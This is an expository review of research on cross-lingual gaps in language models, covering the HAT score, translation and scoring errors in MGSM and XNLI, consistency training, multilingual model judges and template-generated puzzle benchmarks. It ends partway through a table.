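Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models from the Gemini, Gemma, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Claude families on ECLeKTic, MMLU-ProX-Lite and a corrected version of MGSM. On each benchmark, a linear fit between source and target accuracy explained more than 94% of the variation between models. The relation also held for individual languages, with some exceptions for Swahili, Telugu and Bengali on MGSM. Any model that improves in its source language can therefore be expected to improve in the target language too.

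Although the fit is close across a wide range of models, real differences remain. When Gemini-3-Flash's reasoning was reduced from the default level to the minimal one, its source-language accuracy on ECLeKTic fell from 68.5% to 65.7%, and the gap grew from 8.0 to 13.4 points. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, turning reasoning on raised the HAT score on ECLeKTic from 60.4% to 81.7%. More than 95% of its reasoning was in English, whatever the language of the question, though the researchers did not see it translate whole questions first.

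Two comparisons show why they prefer HAT to the older measures:

| Comparison | Target accuracy | Gap | HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B → 120B, ECLeKTic | 18.0% → 25.4% | 1.6 → 2.4 points | 80.1% → 82.2% |
| Gemma-3 1B → 27B, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 14.2% → 39.4% | 2.7 → 6.4 points | 58.4% → 77.2% |

The larger GPT-OSS model has more factual knowledge than the smaller one, but about the same proportion of it carries over between languages. The smaller model's transfer score is 53.5% and the larger model's is 61.0%. Dividing these figures by the HAT scores suggests that perfect transfer would have given only about 67% and 74% respectively, so most of the increase came from more consistent answers in the source language.

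The gap in points is misleading for the Gemma models. The smallest model lost only 2.7 points because its accuracy was low to begin with. The largest lost more points but a smaller share of its accuracy.

Factual transfer seems to improve slowly with size. On ECLeKTic, the four Gemma-3 models, from smallest to largest, had HAT scores of 48.2%, 56.4%, 64.1% and 63.8%, while target accuracy more than quadrupled. Goldman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the Qwen 2.5 family, where overall success kept rising with size but the transfer score gained only about 7 points between 14 billion parameters and a model five times larger. Since the transfer score tends to rise with source accuracy anyway, the real gain may have been smaller.

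### Older and newer models

To look for progress over time, Bajpai and colleagues sorted the models by whether their training data ended before January 2025. They expected the newer models to lie on a separate line, closer to perfect transfer. The median HAT score rose from 90% to 97% on MGSM and from 75% to 93% on MMLU-ProX-Lite. On ECLeKTic, they found no such separation between older and newer models, and they describe progress there as stalled.

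The models were grouped by date, but an algorithm could move newer models into the older group if that made the two lines fit the data better. For MMLU-ProX-Lite, it moved Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the older group but left Claude Haiku 4.5, which has a lower HAT score than either, in the newer one.

The researchers also report a strict split by date, using held-out data:

| Benchmark | Before January 2025 | January 2025 or later |
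|---|---|---|
| MGSM, corrected | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 73.2% | 88.4% |
| ECLeKTic | 65.2% | 75.0% |

Here the ECLeKTic score rises by almost 10 points, and the two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (61.0–69.8% and 70.9–78.2%). The claim that factual transfer has stalled therefore depends on how one groups the models.

Neither grouping isolates the effect of time, because all eight older models are open-weight, while eight of the twelve newer entries are commercial Gemini or Claude models. Comparing similar models within a family is safer and shows less change. On ECLeKTic, Gemma-3-27B had a HAT score of 63.8% and Gemma-4-31B had 68.6%, with overlapping intervals.

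Contamination could also have caused the high scores on the two reasoning benchmarks. A model trained on the MGSM problems in several languages could have a HAT score near 100% without carrying anything over between languages, and Bajpai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot detect this.

### Same and different scripts

Languages that share a script often share the spelling of names, which should make facts easier to carry over. Bajpai and colleagues averaged the HAT scores of all the models separately for target languages with the same script as the source and for those with a different one:

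| Benchmark | Same script | Different script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | 79.1% | 61.7% | +17.4 ± 7.4 points |
| MGSM, corrected | 89.6% | 89.1% | +0.5 ± 2.9 points |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 79.0% | 80.9% | −1.9 ± 1.4 points |

They suggest that script matters on ECLeKTic because a model has to connect a name in one script with what it learned about the same name in another. Arithmetic and general concepts depend less on names.

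Goldman and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.0 Pro are consistent with this. Transfer scores ranged from 23.5% for questions from Portuguese articles asked in Japanese to 100% for questions from German articles asked in Indonesian, which is unrelated to German but also uses the Latin alphabet. Scores also depended on the direction of transfer, averaging 78.6% from Hindi to other languages but 59.6% from other languages to Hindi.

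Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. They kept names in their source-language spelling and put the rest of the question in the target language, which closed 60–70% of the ECLeKTic gap for Gemini 2.0 models. Some of the effect may come from the foreign spelling hinting at the source language. When Goldman and colleagues merely told Gemini 2.0 Flash the source language of each question, its transfer score rose from 62.3% to 70.0%.

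The other two benchmarks show no script effect, but this is weaker evidence. Their source language is English, so the "same script" group for MMLU-ProX-Lite includes Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, which use the Latin alphabet but have far less digital text than Russian or Japanese. The low scores in these three languages could hide any advantage from sharing a script.

### How far to trust the HAT score

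Forcing the line through the origin assumes that a model never answers a question correctly in the target language if it always fails in the source language. This does happen, and *LiveCLKTBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses Goldman and colleagues' two measures, counts it as a separate outcome called "cross-lingual inconsistency". Bajpai and colleagues compared their line with one that could cross the axis anywhere:

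| Benchmark | Median fit (R²), through origin | Median fit (R²), free line | Rank correlation of the resulting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MGSM, corrected | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The free line fits better on all three benchmarks. The choice of line hardly affects the order of the models on ECLeKTic and MMLU-ProX-Lite, but it does on MGSM. Many models solve nearly every MGSM problem in English, so S varies too little to give a good estimate of the slope. For at least a quarter of the models, the line through the origin predicted target pass rates little or no better than a constant would have.

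The HAT score can also be low when average accuracy barely differs between languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.2% of MMLU-ProX-Lite correctly in English and 44.6% in the other languages, yet its HAT score was 76.5%. It must have answered some questions correctly mainly in English and others mainly in other languages. In this respect HAT is closer to a measure of consistency than of accuracy, so a score of 76.5% does not mean that speakers of other languages get about a quarter fewer correct answers.

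Some of the missing quarter may be noise. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate, and errors in S make the fitted slope too shallow. Suppose that true pass rates range evenly from 0 to 1 and transfer is perfect. The average of S² is 1/3, or 0.333. The random error of N attempts adds the average of S(1 − S)/N, which is (1/6)/10, or about 0.017, for ten attempts. The errors in the two languages are independent, so the average of S·T stays at 0.333. The expected slope with many questions is therefore

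0.333 / 0.350 ≈ 0.95

A model with perfect transfer would score about 95%. With five attempts it would score 91%, and with 20 attempts 98%. The bias is larger for a model with many intermediate pass rates and disappears if every pass rate is 0 or 1. A model can therefore raise its HAT score by becoming more consistent in the source language, without transferring any better.

Bajpai and colleagues tested how the number of attempts affects the score, using Gemma-3-4B. On MGSM, the score rose from 80.6% with five attempts to 82.6% with ten and 83.6% with 20, as the calculation would predict. On the other two benchmarks, it did not rise steadily. The researchers conclude that the score is stable, but the confidence intervals on those two benchmarks are 7 to 20 points wide, so a bias of a few points could easily go undetected.

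Wide intervals are a general weakness of the method. For Gemma-3-1B on ECLeKTic, the interval runs from 34.9% to 61.0%. The transfer score is more precise and needs only one attempt per question instead of ten. It may be enough for comparing target languages within one model.

Guessing also distorts HAT scores on multiple-choice tests. If a model picks at random among ten options, every true pass rate is 0.1, so the average of S·T is 0.01 and the average of the measured S² is 0.01 + 0.09/10 = 0.019. The slope is 0.53, so random answers earn a HAT score of 53%. Gemma-3-1B's HAT score of 58.4% on MMLU-ProX-Lite, where questions can have ten options, is not far above this.

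An older measure, the cross-lingual transfer ratio in *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024), corrects for chance:

ratio = (share of right source answers also right in the target language − chance) / (1 − chance)

A random guesser scores zero, but a model that always chooses option A gets the same questions right in every language, so it would score 100% on this ratio and on HAT.

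The improvement from Gemma-3 1B to 27B seems to be real. If chance is 10%, the 1B model scored 6.9 points above chance in English and 4.2 points above it in the other languages, which is 61% of its English margin. The 27B model scored 35.8 points above chance in English and 29.4 in the other languages, or 82%. These percentages are close to the two HAT scores.

### Biased answers and scattered answers

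None of these scores explains why a model answers a factual question correctly in one language but wrongly in another. Piratla and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. The model's most likely answer may be different in the target language, which they call a biased error. Or its most likely answer may be the same but less probable, so its answers vary more.

In this model, each possible answer has a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. A factor α sets how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the highest-scoring answer. For a share π of the questions, the scores are the same in the target language as in the source language, but α is smaller. For the rest, the scores differ, and another answer ranks highest.

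Suppose a Hindi article gives 1992 as the year in which an organisation was founded. The table shows the chance of each answer if α is half as large in the target language:

| Answer | Source language | Target, scattered | Target, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 80% | 58.6% | 20.7% |
| 1990 | 10% | 20.7% | 58.6% |
| 1995 | 10% | 20.7% | 20.7% |

Both kinds of error lower the accuracy of a single answer, but they have different effects when we ask the model the same question many times and take the most common answer. If the errors are scattered, that answer is 1992 in both languages, so agreement rises towards 100%. If they are biased, the most common answer in the target language is 1990, so agreement falls to zero.

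Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, is not a reliable substitute for voting. For one such question, whose correct answer was 1992, Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers averaged 1991.7 at the normal temperature, with a spread of 8.4 years. At temperature zero, it answered 1986 every time.

Piratla and colleagues therefore drew ten answers per question from each of five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from ECLeKTic and a version of MMLU that translates some answer options into other languages. For ECLeKTic, they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between the average source answer and the average target answer. The distance shrank steadily as they averaged more answers. They estimate π at about 0.9 for ECLeKTic and 0.95 for the mixed-language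 MMLU, and conclude that cross-lingual gaps come mostly from scatter.

The distance would shrink even if the model favoured different answers in the two languages, because averages of ten answers are less noisy than single answers. The final distance is therefore more informative than the drop. Piratla and colleagues count how many questions ended within the range expected for pairs of correct answers, which gives the figure of 0.9.

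But that is a share of all questions, including those the model answered correctly in both languages, not just the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.9% of questions correctly in the source language and 49.0% in the target languages, a gap of 10.9 points. If one question in ten has a biased answer, those questions could account for most of the gap.

Questions that ask for a year give better evidence because a program can compare the answers exactly. When each answer was chosen by a vote among ten, the difference between source and target accuracy on these questions was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models tested. But these questions make up less than a fifth of ECLeKTic, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

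Piratla and colleagues also found that source and target answers agreed more often when the model was more confident in the source language. Their theory predicts this. If g is the ratio of the target α to the source α, and there are k possible answers, the probability of the favourite answer in the target language is at least

1 / (1 + (k − 1)^(1−g) · ((1 − c)/c)^g)

where c is its probability in the source language. With ten possible answers and g = 0.5, a source confidence of 90% guarantees only 50% in the target language, and 99% guarantees 77%. The finding fits the theory, but it has another explanation. Well-known facts probably have both higher source confidence and more coverage in other languages.

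The formula also raises a problem for the HAT score, which Piratla helped to develop. HAT assumes a linear relation between source and target pass rates. If the other answers are equally likely, the formula gives the exact target probability, and the relation is a curve. With g, the loss of sharpness between the languages, held fixed, a model would keep 50% of a source pass rate of 0.5, 56% of a rate of 0.9 and 78% of a rate of 0.99, so its HAT score would rise with its source confidence.

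### What repeated sampling can recover

Voting improves accuracy only if the model already gives the right answer more often than any other. With two possible answers and 11 attempts, a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time wins the vote 75% of the time. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 25%. Voting also can't supply a fact that the model never learned in any language.

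Piratla and colleagues tried a cheaper method that needs only one answer. They added five translations of the question to the prompt, none of them in the source language's script:

| Model | Source and target accuracy, question alone | With five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9%, 49.0% | 57.6%, 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7%, 58.9% | 66.9%, 63.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.1%, 36.3% | 39.8%, 41.5% |
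| GPT-5 | 64.6%, 58.6% | 65.9%, 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.3%, 30.9% | 51.4%, 42.9% |

Target accuracy rose for all five models, and the gap shrank or disappeared. Piratla and colleagues take this as further support for the scatter account. The same result would also occur under the biased account, because the translations give the model other spellings of a name, and one of those may help it retrieve a fact it could not retrieve from the original question.

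The method relies on the benchmark's human-checked translations, which an ordinary user would not have. In a small subset where Hebrew and Indonesian each served as source and target, the translations lowered the share of questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in both languages from 46.6% to 31.0%.

### Training models to agree across languages

If a model often answers a question correctly in one language but not in another, developers could train it to give the same answer in both. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did this with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. They started with 1,000 English questions from GSM8K and had the model translate them. The model then answered each question 32 times in each language.

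The reward for an answer was the logarithm of its share of the answers in all languages. If half the answers were 18 and a tenth were 20, an answer of 18 would earn log 0.5, or about −0.7, and 20 would earn log 0.1, or about −2.3. The training never used the correct answers.

Average accuracy on MGSM rose by 7.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 15.1 for the 7B model and 21.7 for the 14B model. For the 14B model, the gap between English and the average of the other ten languages fell from about 32 points to 13. A 7B model trained only on Bengali and French gained 18.2 points on other languages. Accuracy fell in some cases, from 19.8% to 17.6% on Swahili for the 7B model and from 52.4% to 50.3% on English for the 1.5B model.

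Elhady and colleagues also rewarded agreement within each language separately, which shows how much the comparison between languages adds. The smallest model gained 5.6 points this way, compared with 7.8 from rewarding agreement across languages. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 4.6 points, compared with about 15, so most of its benefit came from other languages. Using the English answers alone as the standard raised that model's gain slightly further, from about 15 to 16.8 points.

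Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on English reasoning examples raised its average by 20.4 points, almost as much as training for agreement did. Elhady and colleagues note that the fine-tuned model tended to reason in English before answering in the other language, and that its answers were about three times as long. Some of the improvement from either method may also come from the model writing its final number in a form the scoring program can read.

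Agreement between languages is useful only if the shared answer tends to be right. *Align to the Pivot* (2026) describes a training method that gives a reward of 1 when a model's answer in another language matches its own English answer, 0.1 when it does not, and 0 for a badly formatted answer. The paper treats English accuracy as an upper limit. If the English answer is wrong and the Thai answer is right, this reward pushes the Thai answer towards the mistake.

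Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, let both languages influence the result. They call a model consistent if it gives the same distribution of answers whether one asks it directly or translates the question, asks in the other language and translates the answer back. Their method, direct consistency optimisation (DCO), trains towards a target that combines the two:

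new probability ∝ direct probability × (probability through the other language)^β

Suppose β = 1 and a model gives answer A a probability of 80% in English and 40% in Swahili, with answer B taking the rest. The products are 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for A and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for B, which rescale to 73% for A in both languages. Both languages now favour the answer from the language in which the model was more confident, even if that answer is wrong. Developers can also choose a different β for each language, for instance so that the English probabilities affect the Swahili ones more than the reverse.

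Liu and colleagues measured accuracy alongside consistency on MMMLU, a human translation of MMLU into 14 languages. The table gives the changes in points after training without human-labelled answers, including a result for an earlier method called CALM:

| Model and method | Consistency | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, DCO | +10.6 | +4.0 | +9.6 |
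| Llama3.1-8B, DCO | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, DCO | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, CALM | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

DCO raised both agreement and accuracy for Qwen and Llama. It also raised Aya's agreement but barely improved its accuracy, so much of the new agreement must have been on wrong answers. CALM made Llama's answers agree more often but lowered its accuracy in every group of languages.

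## Translation and scoring errors that imitate a language gap

Measures such as the cross-lingual gap and the HAT score start from a count of right answers in each language. If a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in French, researchers usually conclude that its skill did not carry over. This conclusion holds only if the French question means the same as the English one, the scoring method is equally likely to accept a right answer in either language, and nothing else makes the French version harder.

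Small errors of this kind add up. Suppose a model can solve 98% of a set of problems in both languages. Bad translations give 8% of the French problems a different answer, and the scoring program misreads 10% of the correct French answers. The model's measured accuracy in French is then

0.98 × 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81

so it appears to have a language gap of 17 points.

### Errors in MGSM

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found errors of about this size in MGSM, the parallel set of 250 mathematics problems. They tested 11 models on the original questions, then wrote a better program for extracting the final number and corrected the questions. GPT-5's scores in English and French show the effect of each step:

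| Program and questions | English | French | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, original questions | 97.6% | 80.0% | 17.6 points |
| New program, original questions | 97.6% | 90.0% | 7.6 points |
| New program, corrected questions | 99.6% | 98.4% | 1.2 points |

The new program raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions raised it by another 8.4. The corrections also raised the English score by 2 points, so they narrowed the gap by only 6.4. The remaining gap of 1.2 points is three questions out of 250. By McNemar's test, a gap of that size would arise by chance at least a quarter of the time.

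In the original results, French was the worst language for five of the 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored below Swahili and Telugu. That is hard to believe for a language with so much digital text. Because models from different developers shared this weakness, the test itself was a likely cause.

### Correct numbers that the program misread

The original program came from a widely used version of MGSM on Kaggle, a website for data science. It finds the word "Answer" or its translation, deletes any commas after it and takes the last number, treating a dot as a decimal point. This works for English but not for languages that write numbers differently:

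| Model's answer | Meaning | Original program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (English) | two thousand | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 (French) | two thousand | **2** | 2000 |
| 2 000 (French) | two thousand | **000** | 2000 |
| 18,00 (French) | eighteen | **1800** | 18 |

(Bold marks a misreading.)

The new program takes the last run of digits, dots, commas and spaces, drops a final ".00" or ",00", and deletes the remaining punctuation. It would still misread "18,0" as 180, and Peter and colleagues advise against using it on other tasks without revision.

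In Bengali, models often wrote their answers in Bengali numerals, such as ১৮ for 18, which the original scoring program did not convert. Gemma3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali with the original program and 86.4% with the new one, so most of the apparent failure was in the scoring. Correcting the questions as well raised its score to 91.2%, still 22 questions short of the 100% it scored in English on the corrected questions.

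### Translation errors in the questions

Professional translators produced MGSM, and some of their mistakes are easy to miss. One English problem states that a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". The German version has "jedes weitere Glas", which means "each additional glass". For ten glasses, the English price is 5 × $5 + 5 × $3 = $40, while the German price is $5 + 9 × $3 = $32. The answer key uses the English price, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong. A good reader could similarly fail an MMLU question if a synonym replaced a technical term.

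Another German question asks how many girls are in the scouts instead of how many are not. A third turns "5 less" into "5 times less".

A bad translation can also reward a model for not following the text. One German problem has "Thursday" where the English has "Tuesday", which makes the problem unanswerable as written. Most models guessed the intended day and gave the expected answer. A model that remembered the English problem from its training data could also give the expected answer despite any of these errors.

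The English questions had faults too, and Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of them. In one, Adrien earns $40,000, which is 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rise by 40%. The reference answer for their combined salary is $95,200, which is right only if Lylah earns 30% less than Adrien. As the question is written, the total is about $99,077.

### Whether the repair also removed real difficulties

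To find bad translations, Peter and colleagues gave each question to several models. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslated it and Gemini checked that the relevant facts were still there. The models then tried the new version. If they failed again, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English question.

This procedure stops when the models succeed, which is a problem if the aim is to measure their weaknesses. Suppose a Telugu translation is accurate, but strong models misread its grammar. It would fail the same check as a wrong translation, and replacing it with a version the models find easier would hide a real language gap.

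Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the changes into categories. The most common was greater clarity and precision, followed by the correction of wrong numbers or facts. Clearer wording is justified if the original question was ambiguous, but it may also simplify a sentence that was only difficult.

The concern is greater for the other languages than for French. GPT-5's average gap across the ten languages other than English was 5.4 points with the original program and questions, 3.9 with the new program, and 0.4 with both the new program and the corrected questions. The program's improvements are hard to dispute, but they account for only 1.5 points of the 5-point reduction. The other 3.5 points depend on the corrected questions.

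The corrected test can still detect a gap in weaker models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili, and Gemma3 12B scored 97.2% and 85.2%. These results suggest the repair did not make every question trivial. They are less reassuring about the strongest models, because strong models' failures triggered the changes. Native speakers could settle this by comparing the old and new versions, without knowing which was which, and judging whether each old version was wrong or only harder.

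Peter and colleagues describe MGSM as saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it in every language, and expect that harder tests might still reveal large differences between languages. The same limit applies to newer models' high HAT scores on this corrected version. Peter and colleagues also suspect that some models had seen the problems in training. If those models had seen more of the English versions, the original gap would have been wider as a result.

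### Word overlap lost in translation

An accurate translation can still change how a test works. XNLI's translators worked on each premise separately from its hypothesis. For the premise "The actor praised the director at the premiere" and the hypothesis "The actor praised the director", a translator might choose one German verb for "praised" in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The premise still entails the hypothesis, but the German sentences share fewer words than the English ones.

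Losing word overlap in translation matters because models trained on English inference data tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words, as the HANS tests showed. Conneau and colleagues warned that translation might not preserve the relation between the sentences. But they checked a French sample only for whether the labels still applied, so they could not detect a loss of overlap.

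Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) measured the effect in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-R on English data and tested it on XNLI, where one third of the items are entailments. The model predicted "entailment" for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the items in other languages.

They then translated each English training sentence into Finnish and back, which reduced the word overlap between premise and hypothesis, as translation had done in the test items. After training on this data, XLM-R's average accuracy in the 14 other languages rose from 80.4% to 82.7%, while its English accuracy fell from 90.4% to 89.5%. The gap shrank from 10.0 to 6.8 points, although the model was still trained on the task only in English.

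Artetxe and colleagues reversed the direction of translation by having native speakers write 2,490 new items in Spanish and professionals translate them into English. XLM-R, fine-tuned on the original English data, scored 81.0% on the Spanish items and 77.5% on their English translations. Whether the text was original or translated mattered more here than whether it was in the language used for fine-tuning.

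It's debatable which scores are distorted. Word overlap is a surface cue, so one could argue that it inflates scores on original text and that translation partly removes this advantage. The retrained model did rely less on the cue. On an English test where word overlap is an unreliable guide, its accuracy rose from 67.3% to 76.7%. But its accuracy at recognising opposites fell from 78.4% to 60.6%, so the new training data did not simply improve its comprehension.

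The effect depends on how the translators work. It was weaker in two sets of reading comprehension questions, where translators could see the relevant passage while translating each question. Artetxe and colleagues recommend translating whole documents, writing new items in every language, or writing items in a language other than English and translating them into all the others, which would make the English items translations too.

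### Judges that score languages differently

A program can compare numbers or option letters, but longer answers need a judge. Researchers often use a language model, whose mistakes may depend on the language of the answer.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) asked five models whether the reference answers from five parallel data sets were correct, so the right verdict was always yes. On MGSM, the judges accepted from 56% of the answers (Aya-Expanse) to 85% (GPT-4o).

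Fu and Liu measured the agreement between a judge's verdicts in different languages with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was about 0.3, and the paper concludes that such judges are not yet reliable across languages.

Kappa makes some of the judges look less consistent than they were. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in XQuAD, a set of questions about passages, but had a kappa of only 0.14. A judge that accepted that many answers at random in each language would give matching verdicts in any two languages 95.5% of the time, so a kappa of 0.14 corresponds to about 96% agreement. The results on MGSM are more worrying. GPT-4o's acceptance rate of 85% and kappa of 0.24 imply agreement of about 80%, so its verdicts on the same correct answer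 differed in about one in five comparisons between languages. Consistency was especially poor for languages with little digital text, such as Telugu.

These judges are now old, but a newer judge that gives the same verdict in every language would not necessarily be better. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge variant raised accuracy on MMLU-ProX from 56.2% to 58.5% but lowered kappa from 0.55 to 0.50.

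Biased judges can hide a language gap as well as create one. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that eight evaluators gave the same content different scores depending on its language. The scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, which is large on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew tended to receive high scores and Western European languages low ones. If a model's Hindi answers were really 0.4 points worse than its English ones, a judge with this bias could rate them as equal.

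The bias can change direction when a judge chooses between two answers. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges mostly favoured an English answer over one in another language when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some judges still preferred the English answer, while others preferred the one in the question's language.

Few researchers seem to check for such effects. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual research or for languages with little digital text. It reports that researchers commonly relied on a single judge and tended to trust its verdicts too much.

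### A joint test by national AI safety institutes

Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, compared a model judge with human annotators in ten languages. Singapore's AI safety institute led the exercise, with partners from several other countries and the European Union. They gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, prompts on topics such as crime, privacy and copyright, and the judge and the annotators labelled each response as acceptable or unacceptable.

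The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common disagreement, the response began with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it. The models' safety scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones, so the disagreement in Japanese was larger than the differences the institutes wanted to measure. The institutes used the human verdicts for their safety results.

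Some of the disagreement may come from the annotators. Most languages had only a few annotators, different institutes handled different languages, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The results therefore don't prove that the judge understood Japanese worse than Korean, which had a disagreement rate of 6.7%. In a later exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the institutes used two judges and translated the judges' instructions.

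The Cantonese test shows that an accurate translation may still need a different answer. Canadian annotators assessed the responses under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" has expired in Canada, so a prompt meant to elicit a copyright violation no longer did. In terms of distribution shift, p(y|x) had changed along with the language.

### Puzzles built from short templates

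Jain, Jyothi and colleagues (2026), in *XLGoBench*, try to avoid these problems by generating their questions. A program fills a few sentence templates with random content to create puzzles in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu:

| Puzzle | What the model must find | Usual range of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | A merchant's final wealth after a chain of trades listed out of order | 100–600 trades |
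| Rooms and keys | The final room after using a sequence of keys | 32–2,090 rooms |
| Rooms and keys with chance | The eight most likely final rooms after 15 keys | 9–61 rooms |
| Friendships | The shortest path between two people in a social network | 70–720 friendships |
| Tournament | The ranking of all players by strength | 100–400 matches |

A puzzle uses only about five templates on average, so native speakers can check every translated sentence pattern. Codes such as A1234 replace names, which avoids differences in spelling. The same random settings produce the same puzzles in every language, and a program compares the answers with the known solution. The content is new each time, so a model is unlikely to have memorised it.

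Jain and colleagues tested four models on 20 sizes of each puzzle, with 50 puzzles per size in each language, for a total of about 140,000 prompts. Accuracy was close to 100% on the smallest puzzles and close to zero on the largest. They fitted a smooth curve f(c) to the accuracy in each language, where c is the size of the puzzle, and took the difference at the size c* where a language's curve was furthest from the English one:

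signed maximum divergence = f(c*) in English − f(c*) in the other language

A positive value means that the model did better in English. There are 30 combinations of puzzle and language for each model, and the table counts those whose difference was statistically significant:

| Model | English better | Other language better | Largest advantage for English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 | 53 points (Hindi, rooms and keys) |
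| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 0 | 61 points (Arabic, transactions) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11 | 0 | 21 points (Arabic, transactions) |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 1 | 44 points (Tamil, rooms and keys) |

The exception was GLM-5.1, from a Chinese developer, which scored 25 points higher in Chinese than in English on the friendship puzzle. Tamil and Telugu had the largest gaps overall.

Choosing the puzzle size with the largest difference exaggerates the gaps. On the tournament puzzle, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy differed by up to 35 points between English and Telugu, but its average across all sizes was 42.7% in English and 34.5% in Telugu, a difference of about 8 points. This choice can't explain the overall pattern, though, because random noise would favour other languages about as often as English, and the significant results favour English by 58 to 1.

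The curves also show why a saturated test can miss a gap. Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly all of the smallest room puzzles in both English and Hindi. On puzzles with around 670 rooms, it solved about 86% in English and 32% in Hindi. A fixed set of small puzzles would have shown no difference between the languages.

### Other explanations for the puzzle gaps

A seriously wrong template should cause errors on small puzzles too, but the models made hardly any. Jain and colleagues also translated templates back into English and tested the two Gemini models on them, and accuracy did not change significantly. This is a weaker check, because translating an awkward Telugu sentence back into English may make it sound natural.

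Jain and colleagues kept the rules and output format instructions in English in every prompt, to avoid penalising models that follow instructions poorly in other languages. As a result, only the non-English prompts mixed two languages. They argue that current models cope well with mixed prompts, but their main experiment doesn't test this. They could test it by combining an English puzzle with Hindi instructions.

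Prompt length may also contribute. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the same puzzle can need many more tokens in one language than another. A model might then lose track of a long Telugu prompt even though it understands each sentence. Models whose token counts varied widely between languages, such as GLM-5.1, did not clearly have larger gaps, but Jain and colleagues leave the question open.

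Shorter reasoning in other languages is not a good general explanation for the gap. Reasoning length was significantly related to the size of the gap in only two of the 20 model-puzzle combinations. Most models also tended to reason in English whatever the language of the prompt.

### Why a gap is sufficient but not necessary evidence

Jain and colleagues describe a gap on their puzzles as a sufficient but not necessary sign of a cross-lingual deficit. It is sufficient because the abstract problem is the same in both languages. If the templates are correct and the mixed prompts do no harm, a model that solves the puzzle less often in Telugu has a deficit in Telugu, whether the cause is its understanding of the language or the number of tokens. Either cause would give a Telugu speaker with a similar task more wrong answers.

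A model can have a deficit in a language without showing a gap on these puzzles, because the puzzles only repeat a few plain sentences, such as a statement that two people are friends. A model could interpret every such sentence correctly in Telugu and still misread a passive, miss a joke or write clumsy prose. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no significant gap in any language on the friendship puzzle but had a significant gap in all six languages on the tournament puzzle, so testing it on the friendship puzzle alone would have missed the problem.

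## Separating word order from vocabulary, script and training data

A Telugu puzzle differs from its English original in vocabulary, word endings, word order and script. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, also treats the two versions differently, and the model was probably pretrained on far less Telugu than English. A cross-lingual gap measures the combined effect of these differences, so it can't show which of them matter.

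In the German versions of the example sentence, case endings show who praised whom, as word order does in English. If a model takes "Den Regisseur lobte der Schauspieler" to mean that the director did the praising, it may have applied English word order, or it may never have learned what "den" indicates. Both lead to the same wrong answer, which makes the factors hard to separate.

Some researchers therefore construct languages that differ from a real one in a single, known respect. The table applies the main alterations to "The actor praised the director":

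| Alteration | Result | What changes |
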